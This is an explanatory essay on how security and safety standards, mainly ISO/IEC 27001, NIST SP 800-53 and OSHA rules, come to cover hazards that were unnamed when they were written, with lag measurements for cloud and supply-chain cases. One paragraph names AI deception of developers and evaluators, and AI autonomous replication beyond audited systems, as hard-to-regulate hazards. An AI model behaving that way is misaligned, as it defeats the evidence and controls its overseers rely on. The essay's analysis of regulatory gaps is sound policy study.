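# How standards and regulations absorb hazards that were unnamed when they were written

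## What does it mean for a rule to cover a hazard nobody had named?

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify organisations that meet it. In October 2014, the file-storage company Dropbox announced that its business service had been certified (Dropbox, 2014). Its customers' files were stored on Amazon's cloud at the time, but the standard's list of safeguards had no entry for cloud services until October 2022.

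Dropbox launched its own storage only in early 2015, according to iPhone in Canada's *Dropbox Announces Custom-Built Infrastructure As They Move Off Amazon's AWS*, and Fortune (2016) reported that it held more than 90% of users' data by March 2016. So the auditors had assessed a company whose main asset was stored on another company's machines, using a list that covered suppliers in general terms but had no control specifically for cloud services. This broke no rules. Committees, agencies and legislatures write rules around the hazards they know, and new technology then creates others.

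*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) discusses this mismatch in speed, usually called the pacing problem, and argues that AI needs its own rules. It rejects Easterbrook's 1996 "Law of the Horse" argument that general legal principles can deal with new technology and that special statutes for each invention are a mistake. The Dropbox certificate can be used to support either position. The standard didn't mention cloud services for eight years, which favors specific rules, but auditors still applied it to a cloud customer, which favors general ones.

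### Hazard, risk and control

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, usually called Guide 51. Guide 51  defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. These are the commonly used definitions. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage.

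Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The hazard is the same for two hospitals, but the risk is smaller for the one that keeps tested backups offline. The backups are a control, meaning a safeguard that a standard lists. Guide 51 counts injury and damage to health, property or the environment as harm, and security standards apply the same reasoning to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Security specialists often say "threat" when an attacker is behind the hazard.

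According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the public misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". A product can therefore be safe in the technical sense and still contain a danger that no one has described. The guide also warns drafters that a clean incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk, so such a history is not enough reason to leave a hazard off a list.

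Distinguishing hazard from risk matters because estimating a risk requires some idea of its probability and severity, and nobody has either for a hazard that has not been described. The law professor Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is "a choice with consequences". Kaminski says risk regulation works best on problems that regulators can quantify, and usually assumes that people will adopt the technology, so the task is to fix it. Bans and lawsuits start from other assumptions, and a text can name a hazard or forbid an activity well before anyone can quantify the risk.

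### Who writes the texts, and whom they bind

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade distinguishes technical regulations from standards. Governments impose technical regulations and compliance is mandatory, while compliance with standards is voluntary, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, notes that a standard may become a technical regulation if a law mandates it. The agreement also requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A gap in an international standard can therefore pass into national law.

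ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies. They work through technical committees and cannot compel anyone to follow their standards. The standards bind a company when a statute requires them or when a customer writes them into a contract, for instance by requiring a supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

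The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops Federal Information Processing Standards, which are mandatory for some organisations and voluntary for others. The Secretary of Commerce approves the standards, and according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, the applicability section of each one specifies when federal agencies must follow it. The governing statute, the Federal Information Security Management Act, also applies to state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid, and to companies with government contracts. National security systems are exempt, and everyone else may choose whether to use the standards.

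A catalogue of advice can become compulsory when binding rules refer to it. The federal standard FIPS 200 requires agencies to select their security controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53 (NIST, 2006). White House budget office policy also required agencies to follow NIST guidance, and NIST expected existing systems to comply within one year of publication. Private firms with no government business can use the same catalogue for free but don't have to follow it.

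Sector regulators are government agencies with legal power over one industry, such as banking, health care or electricity. Their regulations bind the firms they oversee from a date set in the rule or statute. Many regulators also publish guidance, which is usually not legally binding, but a firm may be unwise to ignore it because the same agency inspects the firm.

### Four ways a text takes in a new hazard

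The easiest way to make a rule cover a new hazard is to read its existing words as including that hazard. The International Telecommunication Union's *Cloud computing* reprints a passage that does this openly. The passage treats using a cloud service as "a kind of supplier relationship" in which the customer is the acquirer and the provider is the supplier, so the existing clause on suppliers applies. Regulators can do the same with statutes. As Currie and colleagues recount, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release in late 2022, and it did not need a new law on chatbots to do so.

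An existing rule can be reinterpreted to cover a new hazard only to the extent that the hazard resembles those the rule already covers. In February 2011 a participant in the revision of ISO/IEC 27002, the catalogue of controls that accompanies 27001, drafted a control specifically for cloud computing, and later published the text in the SecAware blog post *Rejected ISO/IEC 27002 control on cloud computing* (2014). The draft described a provider going out of business as "basically the same issue as with all suppliers". It also covered two matters that readers of a general supplier clause would be less likely to think of: separating different organisations' data on the same cloud, and obtaining the provider's system logs as evidence after an incident.

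A standards body can instead add a supplement, often called a profile or overlay, that applies an existing standard to one technology or threat without rewriting it. ISO/IEC (2015) issued one for cloud services, ISO/IEC 27017, which gives providers and customers extra guidance on existing controls and adds some new ones. An organisation that certifies against the main text alone doesn't have to read the supplement.

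Revision changes the main text itself. SecAware blog's *ISO/IEC 27002 update* (2022) used the word "finally" to welcome a new cloud control in that year's edition. The list of controls in the annex to ISO/IEC 27001 followed in October, in a new edition. Lubbert's *What's the Difference Between ISO 27001:2013 and ISO 27001:2022?* (2023) describes that edition as a moderate update.

These methods can interfere with each other. The working group rejected the 2011 draft when separate cloud standards were already planned, and the blogger, who wrote that draft, recalls a squabble between supporters of the different approaches. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 covered cloud services in a single 13-word sentence, which placed them in the information technology supply chain. The blogger is not a neutral witness, but the account suggests that a planned supplement can become a reason to leave the main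 text unchanged.

The remaining option is a new instrument. Currie and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and, in one passage, say that the release of generative AI models spurred it. That cannot be quite right, because the proposal that Kaminski cites dates from April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. They also say that the EU accelerated the negotiations after ChatGPT to address foundation models, the broadly trained systems on which chatbots run, which fits the dates better. The Act therefore had to cover a technology newer than the one it was written for before it passed.

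### Measuring the delay

Complaints that rules lag behind technology seldom come with a number. Four dates are enough to supply one.

| Date | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Recognition date: the relevant experts have publicly described the hazard |
| G | The first official guidance on the hazard appears |
| T | The main text of the standard or regulation first names the hazard |
| B | Compliance becomes mandatory |

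The two measures are:

absorption lag = T − R

full delay = B − R

If the dates fall in the order of the table, the full delay splits into three stretches:

B − R = (G − R) + (T − G) + (B − T)

These are the wait for any official guidance, the wait for that guidance to reach the main text, and the transition period before anyone must comply. The order can vary. A regulation may take effect on the day it first names a hazard, so that B equals T. A voluntary standard that no law or contract ever adopts has no B.

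T is the date a text first names a hazard, however briefly. For cloud services in ISO/IEC 27002, T is 2013 because of the 13-word sentence, although a control devoted to them came more than eight years later. The lag measures changes in wording, not in protection. A careful company may guard against a hazard long before T, and a careless one may still be exposed after B.

R is the hardest date to determine. The rejected cloud control, for example, has two possible dates, because its author submitted it to the committee in February 2011 and posted it publicly in April 2014. ISO/IEC 27001 gained its cloud control in October 2022, so the lag is eleven years and eight months from the first date or eight and a half years from the second. Whether a submission to a standards committee counts as public therefore changes the lag by more than three years. Neither date is necessarily the right R for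 cloud computing, since other experts were also discussing it.

Hindsight makes this worse, because once a hazard is notorious, someone can nearly always find an early paper that foresaw it. Using that paper's date as R, the start of the lag, makes the lag longer. If R is instead the date of the first major disaster, the lag is shorter and the committee looks quicker to act, even though Guide 51 advises committees not to wait for an incident record. The defensible approach is to state R for each case, explain the choice, and show how much the lag would change with a rival date.

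The other bias comes from how cases are chosen. Cloud computing, supply-chain attacks and ransomware are natural subjects because they are well known. Hazards that existing wording handled without difficulty rarely become famous, so a sample of famous hazards will tend to exaggerate the harm caused when a rule doesn't name a hazard. Such a sample also omits false alarms, and therefore the cases in which a committee was right to wait.

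Fame can also bias the lag downwards, because public pressure probably makes committees act faster. A hazard that a text still does not name has no T, so any average of completed lags leaves it out. Suppose experts recognised five hazards in the same year, and a standard named three of them after four, six and eight years but still has not named the other two after twelve. The three completed lags average six years. Counting the other two as twelve years each raises the average to 8.4 years, which is a minimum because those two lags have not ended.

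A partial remedy is to start from what experts were proposing at the time, whether or not it was adopted. The same blogger proposed new or changed controls for industrial control systems, computer rooms, software development and business continuity. These areas were less glamorous than the hazards that made headlines. Rejected proposals of this kind are hard to collect because committees don't usually publicize them.

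### Lists and open-ended provisions

ISO/IEC 27001 contains both of the main devices for dealing with hazards. One is the annex, a closed list of named controls that an auditor can check one by one. The list had 114 controls in the 2013 edition and 93 in the 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. It became shorter without becoming narrower, because the committee merged 56 old controls into 24 and added 11 new ones.

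The same standard also has an open-ended provision, which applies to hazards the standard does not name. It requires organisations to carry out periodic risk assessments suited to what AWS (2010), Amazon's cloud business, called "ever-changing threat scenarios". Together with the general controls on suppliers, this provision meant a certificate could cover cloud services even though the standard listed no cloud control. Providers could be certified as well as customers. Amazon's *Independent audit verifies that AWS meets detailed standards for security best practices* (2010) announced certification of its data centres and of the storage service that Dropbox was using when it later gained its own certificate.

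Drafters choose knowingly between listing hazards and writing an open-ended provision. Guide 51 tells them to decide whether the committee will assess the risks, for "specific and known hazards", or the users of the standard will, for hazards they identify themselves. It suggests an annex of known hazards and asks for verifiable requirements. Compliance is easier to verify against a list. Network Computing's *Amazon's EC2 Gains Key ISO Security Certification* (2010) cautioned that Amazon's certificate showed that certain types of controls were in place, but not exactly which. An open-ended provision covers more hazards than a list, but how many it catches depends on the skill and honesty of whoever looks for them. The same is true of a general duty, which is a legal duty to keep people safe that does not list the dangers.

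This choice matters more for AI. The SecAware blog praised the 2022 catalogue but advised readers who wanted guidance on AI to look elsewhere. Two AI hazards are especially hard for either device to handle. One is deceptive behaviour, in which an AI system misleads its developers, users or evaluators about what it did, can do or is pursuing. This can spoil the evidence a risk assessment relies on. The other is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help, possibly on machines well outside the organisation whose controls the auditor checked.

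## How is a standard or regulation revised, and where does the time go?

Procedure accounts for part of every absorption lag. After a committee or agency decides to add a hazard, it still has to draft the text, show it to the people who will have to follow it, answer objections, and then vote or issue a rule. ISO, NIST and US regulators each do this differently. US workplace safety rules have taken the longest of the cases below, largely because the agency has to justify them well enough to withstand a court challenge, which ISO and NIST don't have to do.

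### The stages of an ISO revision

In 2026, ISO and IEC merged their separate procedures into common directives, ISO/IEC (2026), which took effect on 5 October (Rossi, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, 2026). A new standard begins with a proposal, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to supply experts. The committee can start a revision at any time without such a ballot, and needs a two-thirds majority only if it wants to widen the standard's scope.

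| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (new standards only) | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | No separate limit |
| Committee draft | Committee members send comments | 8 weeks, extendable to 16 |
| Enquiry draft | All national standards bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
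| Final draft | All national standards bodies vote again | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO's central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

In both the enquiry vote and the final vote, two-thirds of the committee members who vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons.

A revision that passes through each stage once spends 26 weeks in consultation and voting. The directives also allow up to 54 weeks for the office work in between: 4 to compile the comments on the committee draft, 16 to submit the agreed text, 16 to prepare the final draft after the enquiry vote, 12 to circulate it and 6 to publish. Even an unopposed revision can therefore take 80 weeks, about a year and a half, plus the time the experts need to write the working draft.

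The rest of the time goes into reaching agreement. Committees have to respond to every comment, and they circulate further drafts until the chair judges there is consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to a hearing but no veto. ISO's central office cancels a project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to 12 months. A committee may also study a subject for up to 24 months before the project formally starts, and that time doesn't count toward the 36-month limit.

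Until October 2026 committees chose between development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. In an ISO planning chart, the 24-month and 36-month plans both set aside roughly the last year for translation, the enquiry vote, the resolution of comments and publication. The 24-month plan was shorter because it allowed about one year for drafting before that, instead of two.

The 24-month track may be too short. In *ISO 7372 development timeline* (2024), ISO/TC 154, the committee for trade and administrative documents, moved one revision to the 36-month track within months of registering it, because the project leader thought the time insufficient. The longer track allows a lot of time at the start. ISO/TC 154's *Adoption of a revision of ISO 34000 with no scope expansion* (2025) launched the revision of a vocabulary for dates and times in September 2025. Although the scope is not changing, national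 bodies will wait 19 months to comment on the committee draft, which is due in April 2027. Publication is due in October 2028.

The 2026 directives abolished the tracks and kept the 36-month limit for everyone. They added one shortcut, which lets a chair skip the committee draft without a committee decision and saves at least eight weeks. They advise against using it where it could compromise consensus or quality.

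### The last date for new material

For a new hazard, the date when a committee stops accepting technical changes matters as much as the publication date. The formal cutoff is the final draft. After that, the committee can correct only errors, and ISO keeps technical comments for the next review.

In practice, a committee may stop accepting new technical content much earlier. *Losing faith in ISO27k* (2026), an essay by someone with 30 years' involvement in the ISO/IEC 27000 standards, predicts that the update of ISO/IEC 27002 now beginning will take two to five years. It predicts that the committee will largely settle the technical changes "within the first year or so", and that editors will increasingly reject suggestions made after mid-2027 as out of scope. An edition published in 2029 or 2030 would then already be two or three years out of date. The forecast comes from a disillusioned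 insider, but it is based on earlier revisions. Five years would now exceed ISO's limit unless part of that time went into preliminary study.

An early freeze on content can lengthen the lag. Suppose a revision takes three years and the committee stops accepting new content after the first. A hazard that experts recognise just after that date misses the edition that appears two years later. If the committee begins another three-year revision at once, the hazard enters the text about five years after experts recognised it. If the committee instead waits five years for a scheduled review before starting that revision, the lag is about ten years.

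ISO has until now required committees to review each standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. According to Rossi, this system will be replaced from May 2027 by "stability dates", until which the committee expects a document to stay unchanged. Five years remains the maximum for a first edition, but each confirmation can set a new date up to 12 years ahead.

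ISO now gives committees less time to finish a revision but more time before they must consider starting one. Committees can still open a revision whenever they like, so the longer interval does not prevent a quick response to a new hazard, but it does remove a prompt to review the standard. A committee that confirms a standard in 2028 could leave it alone until 2040 without breaking any rule.

### From publication to compliance

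Companies' certificates don't move to a new edition immediately, because auditors need to learn the new text and organisations have to compare their existing controls with it. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, sets the timetable. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) allowed 36 months for the transition.

Certifiers could keep issuing first certificates against the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 until the end of April 2024, eighteen months after the 2022 edition appeared. Existing certificates against the 2013 edition remained valid until 31 October 2025 at the latest. The Irish certifier NSAI applied the same deadline to its clients in its *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy*.

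The transition required little work. IAF required at least half a day of extra audit time if the auditor combined the check with a recertification audit, and at least one day otherwise. It wrote that the impact on certified organisations "need not be significant". The length of the transition probably reflects the audit schedule more than the difficulty of the changes, since certifiers could add the check to audits that were already due.

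B − T was therefore three years for the cloud control that the 2022 edition added. The full delay was fourteen years and eight months, counted from the rejected draft of February 2011.

### Drafts, editions and minor releases at NIST

NIST publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, revises the text and issues a final version. It has no national members whose votes it needs, and it decides how long each step takes. The time can vary a great deal even for one document.

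NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies methods such as corrupting a system's training data or feeding it malicious inputs, and lists possible defences. In December 2020 NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, was still reviewing comments on an early draft. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) announced a new draft in March 2023, under a different document number. The comment period lasted until 30 September. *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing 'adversarial machine learning'* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that the agency wanted the long window to encourage extensive public input.

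NIST now puts the year in the document number of *Adversarial Machine Learning* and replaces the whole text with each edition. It published the 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) on 24 March of that year, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. The draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026) followed on 9 November 2026, less than twenty months later. The public has 39 days to comment, until 18 December, compared with nearly seven months in 2023.

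Dated editions suit this taxonomy because it defines terms and imposes no duties, so nobody needs a transition period. New editions still create work for anyone who cites it. The taxonomy has had three series numbers since 2020, and the latest draft refers to "SI systems", the abbreviation for "super intelligence" that US federal documents adopted in autumn 2026. A company that wrote the 2025 terms into a contract would have to check whether they still meant the same thing.

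The control catalogue SP 800-53 is harder to replace because federal agencies have to follow it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the fifth revision. On 27 August 2025, NIST changed it through a minor release, numbered 5.2.0. The release added one control and two enhancements (additions to existing controls), revised one existing enhancement, and updated the explanatory discussion in six places.

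A minor release lets NIST add a safeguard without reopening the whole catalogue, and users can see exactly what changed. But release 5.2.0 also changed cross-references in many other controls. NIST maintains tables that match its catalogue to ISO/IEC 27001, and warns that matched controls are not necessarily equivalent. An organisation that uses both may therefore have to recheck its comparison when either one changes.

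### How long OSHA takes to make a rule

To issue a binding regulation, a US agency normally follows the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites comments, considers them and publishes a final rule. The White House budget office reviews significant drafts before publication. Anyone the rule harms can generally challenge it in court.

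Since a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has also had to show that a hazard poses a "significant risk" to workers before it can set a standard. It must show, too, that the required safeguards are technically and economically feasible in every affected industry. It must hold a public hearing if anyone asks for one, and an administrative law judge may let participants cross-examine witnesses.

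For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 58 standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 and classed as significant. OSHA took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, to develop and issue each one. On average, it spent 54 of those months, more than half, before publishing a proposed rule, and the other 39 turning the proposal into a final rule.

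OSHA finished the quickest standard in 15 months, but a standard for scaffolds in construction took 19 years, from 1977 to 1996. The average time rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

These figures understate the wait for protection. GAO counted from when OSHA publicly signalled that it had begun work, which may be long after experts recognised the hazard. The sample also leaves out standards that were still unfinished. OSHA staff told GAO that they had been working on silica dust since 1997, on beryllium since 2000 and on walking and working surfaces since 2003. OSHA issued the three rules in 2016 and 2017, roughly 13 to 19 years after starting work.

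GAO identified the causes of delay mainly by interviewing officials and outside experts, who most often blamed the procedures that Congress and successive presidents had added since 1980, changes in priorities, and strict court review. Officials estimated that consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months, and that designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. The political appointees who run OSHA typically stay about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes, and new ones tend to bring new priorities.

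Courts also hold OSHA to a stricter test than most agencies. They uphold a typical regulation unless they find it arbitrary or unlawful, but OSHA must support its standards with "substantial evidence." Officials said this forces them to research every industrial process in which the hazard occurs.

OSHA seems to finish standards faster when it has a deadline. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in 55 months on average, about half the time it took for the others. The deadlines may not account for the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. Health standards took about two years less on average than safety standards, which surprised GAO's experts, who thought health standards were harder to write. Deadlines may be part of the reason, since six of the nine standards with a timetable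 were health standards.

GAO itself made a narrower recommendation, that OSHA work more consistently with the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, on the evidence for new standards. The two agencies signed a formal agreement in April 2014, and GAO lists the recommendation as implemented. Better access to research may shorten the years before a proposal, but it doesn't change the legal tests or the turnover of appointees.

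### Changing many rules at once

The quickest standard in GAO's sample was a 1989 OSHA rule that set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 airborne substances. OSHA combined them because it had inherited limits for hundreds of substances, and revising those one at a time would have taken decades at its normal pace. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992, ruling that OSHA had not adequately shown, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced the risk as far as feasible. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards in this way again.

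ISO succeeded with a much lighter change in February 2024, when it amended about thirty management system standards at once, including ISO/IEC 27001, to mention climate change. These standards share the same core text, so the same two sentences fitted all of them. One requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. The other is a note that interested parties, such as customers, can have requirements related to climate change.

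ISO and IAF explained that the amendment did not change the standards' intent, because existing clauses already required organisations to consider any outside issue that could affect their management systems. Because the amendment only named a hazard that these open-ended clauses covered, it was easy to apply across many fields. Its effect was also limited, since an organisation may conclude that climate change is not relevant to it and add no new control. OSHA's rule, by contrast, would have imposed hundreds of specific limits, with costs for identifiable industries, and the court wanted evidence for each limit.

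The Clean Air Act avoids part of this problem by listing hazardous air pollutants in the statute and directing the Environmental Protection Agency to set technology-based standards for their sources. The list has 187 pollutants, and the agency doesn't have to prove again that each one is dangerous before it sets those standards. It must also review the standards at least every eight years, whereas OSHA doesn't have to review its standards on any schedule. The agency has a clear mandate for the listed pollutants, but its officials still complained to GAO of insufficient funding and court-imposed deadlines.

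### Emergency rules

OSHA can also issue an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect the day it is published, without prior notice or comment. The agency must determine that workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard, and that the emergency standard is necessary to protect them. It must then complete the rulemaking procedure and replace the emergency standard with a permanent one within six months.

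OSHA issued nine of these standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or annulled all or part of five. The last concerned asbestos, already a well-known hazard. OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found the projections too uncertain to establish a grave danger over so short a period, and said that this kind of analysis deserved public scrutiny. It also thought OSHA could achieve many of the same benefits by enforcing its existing standard more strictly.

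After that decision, OSHA issued no emergency standard for the rest of the period GAO studied, although its records show 23 petitions for one. The six-month limit is a serious obstacle in itself, because the agency must collect evidence in that time that normally takes it several years. OSHA used the power again in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of its emergency rules required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated or tested, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

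The Mine Safety and Health Administration has had more success with emergency standards. It issued five between 1987 and GAO's report, and nobody challenged any of them in court. Its statute has a similar grave-danger requirement, but the agency regulates a single industry, its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and courts review its standards under a more lenient test. Emergency powers probably work best for a regulator that already knows its industry well.

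### What the faster routes cost

ISO also has quick routes that require less agreement. To meet an urgent market need, a committee can publish a Publicly Available Specification after one eight-week ballot and a simple majority. The document expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type. ISO/IEC permit competing specifications on the same subject, so a company could find two sets of requirements where a full standard would have contained only one.

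Hurrying a standard also takes experts away from other work. OSHA normally assigns about five people to a new standard. In the late 1990s it rushed to complete an ergonomics rule, intended to prevent injuries from repetitive or strenuous work, and published the final version a year after the proposal. Congress then annulled it. Officials told GAO that the rule had taken nearly 50 full-time staff from the standards office, half of the agency's economists and seven or eight lawyers, and that work on other standards was delayed.

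Frequent changes are expensive for those who must comply. For each new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, a certified organisation must compare the texts, update its list of applicable controls and pay for extra audit time. If ISO published an edition every year and kept the three-year transition, certificates against four different editions would be valid at once.

Small amendments leave users to piece the current text together from several documents, so ISO allows no more than two separate amendments before it requires a new edition. According to IAF, this limit is why ISO/IEC 27001 has a 2022 edition. The committee had prepared an amendment to update the list of controls, but the standard had already reached the limit with two earlier corrections. The new edition also had to adopt the latest version of the text that all management system standards share, which brought in changes unrelated to the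 controls.

Borrowing another body's standard is faster still, but the borrower then has to keep it current. In 1970 Congress told OSHA to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it skip the usual procedure, including public comment. Hundreds of OSHA's requirements still refer to or derive from about 200 of these standards. When GAO reported in 2012, the vast majority of them had not changed since OSHA adopted them, despite decades of advances in machinery and equipment.

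## How long did ISO and NIST take to add cloud, supply-chain attacks and ransomware?

ISO added a cloud control to ISO/IEC 27001 eleven years after NIST defined cloud computing. NIST took at least as long to expand its supply-chain control into a family of controls. Neither body has written a control specifically for ransomware, although NIST has published a profile for it. The two bodies had mentioned cloud services and supply-chain attacks in a sentence or a single control years before covering them more fully, so the lag depends heavily on whether a brief mention counts.

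### Cloud computing

The recognition date (R) used here for cloud computing is September 2011, when NIST published its definition. Amazon began renting out storage in March 2006 and computing power that August, but a launch only puts a technology on sale, so neither is a good recognition date. September 2011 is a late choice, which makes ISO look faster. The rejected control of February 2011, reprinted on the SecAware blog, already defined the cloud in almost the same words as NIST, which had been circulating drafts since 2009. The control also warned that a provider might withdraw the service unilaterally, take control of the customer's data or fail to report an incident.

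NIST updated its own catalogue fairly quickly. NIST's *Security Control Catalog* (2013) dates Revision 4 of SP 800-53 to April 2013, nineteen months after NIST published its definition of cloud computing. The trade publication SecurityInfoWatch reported that the new controls and enhancements addressed issues specific to cloud computing, among other things.

The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, which has one sentence on cloud services, came out late that year. *A.15.1.3 Information and communication technology supply chain*, a page by the cloud-management company Cloudaware, reproduces the matching supply-chain control in ISO/IEC 27001. The control requires supplier agreements to address the security risks of the technology supply chain but does not mention the cloud. An organisation had to read the advice in ISO/IEC 27002 to learn that this requirement covered cloud services.

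ISO's first full guidance on cloud security was ISO/IEC 27017, a supplement published on 30 November 2015. It covered problems particular to the cloud, such as services that cross legal jurisdictions and customers who have "limited visibility into the implementation of controls" (quoted from the ITU's reprint).

The main text took much longer. Mackie (2022), in *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, dates the start of the revision to March 2018, the draft for national votes to January 2021 and publication to February 2022. The revision took just under four years, and it began nearly four and a half years after the 2013 edition.

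Counted from September 2011, the full delay for the cloud control was fourteen years and one month:

| Stretch | Length |
|---|---|
| NIST's definition to the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 | about 2 years |
| 2013 edition to the start of the next revision | nearly 4½ years |
| Revision of ISO/IEC 27002 | 3 years 11 months |
| Transfer of the new controls to ISO/IEC 27001 | 8 months |
| Transition period for certified organisations | 3 years |

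The longest stretch was the one in which nobody was revising the catalogue. A faster drafting procedure would not have shortened it.

The control ISO eventually added, 5.23, is one sentence long. According to Cloudaware's *5.23 Information security for use of cloud services*, it requires organisations to establish processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services, in line with their own security requirements. Including leaving is useful because a provider may close or withdraw its service. *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes that ISO recommends documenting these processes but does not require it.

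Since October 2025, certified organisations have had to consider cloud services explicitly, but they can leave out control 5.23 if they justify the decision. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation chooses its controls from its own risk assessment and then compares them with the annex. IAF says this is meant to confirm that the organisation has not overlooked a control it needs, and accepts that the comparison may turn up nothing. Auditors then check the new controls the organisation has chosen.

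The supplement also needed updating. ISO (2026) lists the second edition of ISO/IEC 27017 as a publication of July 2026, more than ten years after the first. Work on it had begun in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017*, a page from the same consultancy as the SecAware blog. It adds four cloud controls to the 93 in the main catalogue:

- a division of security roles between the customer and the provider
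- an agreement on those roles with the other party
- separation between customers who share the same virtual machines and networks
- detection and prevention of unauthorised use of cloud services, such as staff signing up for a service on their own

The 2011 draft had already called for clear boundaries of responsibility and separation of different organisations' data. ISO27001security still considers the second edition too simple, because it treats the cloud as a relationship between one customer and one provider, although many services depend on a chain of suppliers.

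The 2015 edition followed the clause structure of the previous ISO/IEC 27002. For more than four years after February 2022, anyone using it with the current ISO/IEC 27002 had to match two numbering schemes. In 2024, while the revision was in progress, ISO/IEC reviewed the 2015 edition and confirmed it as current. A committee can cover a new technology quickly with a supplement, but the supplement goes out of date when the main text changes.

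### Supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a supplier. For example, an attacker may tamper with equipment in transit or hide malicious code in a software update. NIST first published SP 800-53 in 2005 and added a control for supply-chain attacks in Revision 3, published in August 2009. *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Ross, 2009) describes that revision as the first major update since December 2005.

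In the control, SA-12, NIST told organisations to protect against supply-chain threats and left a blank where each had to fill in its own measures. NIST suggested possible measures in seven enhancements. These included buying all the spare parts at the start, reviewing suppliers before signing a contract, using trusted shipping and warehouses, and commissioning penetration tests of delivered products.

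Several of SA-12's suggestions concern tampering between the factory and the customer. Trusted shipping, for example, does not stop malicious code that a reputable supplier unknowingly sends out in an update. Anyone who calculates the lag from SA-12 is therefore treating two rather different attacks as one hazard because both are called supply-chain attacks.

SA-12 was also compulsory only for high-impact systems. NIST classes federal systems as low, moderate or high impact according to how much harm a breach would do. It did not make the seven enhancements compulsory at any level. The same was true of SA-14, a control in the same revision that told agencies to rebuild or custom-develop critical components they could not safely buy.

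NIST then wrote separate guidance on supply-chain risk, SP 800-161. Boyens, Paulsen and colleagues (2013) published a draft, *Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, in August 2013. NIST (2015) issued the final version under the same title that April and replaced it with a revised edition in May 2022. The White House Office of Management and Budget gave SP 800-161 some legal weight through Circular A-130, whose current version, issued in 2016, requires agencies to write supply-chain plans as SP 800-161 describes.

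NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes for any organisation. The 2014 edition included identifying the organisation's role in the supply chain. Version 1.1, published in April 2018, added a category for managing supply-chain risk. The first outcome in that category, which Cloudaware's *SA-12 Supply Chain Protection* lists beside the old control, is that the organisation's stakeholders have agreed to its risk management processes. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, moved the category into a new group called Govern, alongside strategy and policy. It also covers monitoring and improving the processes.

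The large change to SP 800-53 came with Revision 5, which NIST published on 23 September 2020. Federal News Network's *OMB's regulatory review is creating a backlog of cyber standards* reported that NIST had been waiting for the White House budget office to finish reviewing the revision. NIST says that earlier editions had a single supply-chain control and that the new one has a family of them. This slightly understates what the earlier editions covered, since they also had SA-14 and the control enhancements.

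One control in the family, SR-3, requires an organisation to work with designated staff to set up a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in its supply chain. CSF Tools' *SR-3* traces part of the control to the fifteenth enhancement of SA-12, so NIST had been adding optional suggestions since 2009. The main advance was that organisations had to comply with SR-3 for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems alike.

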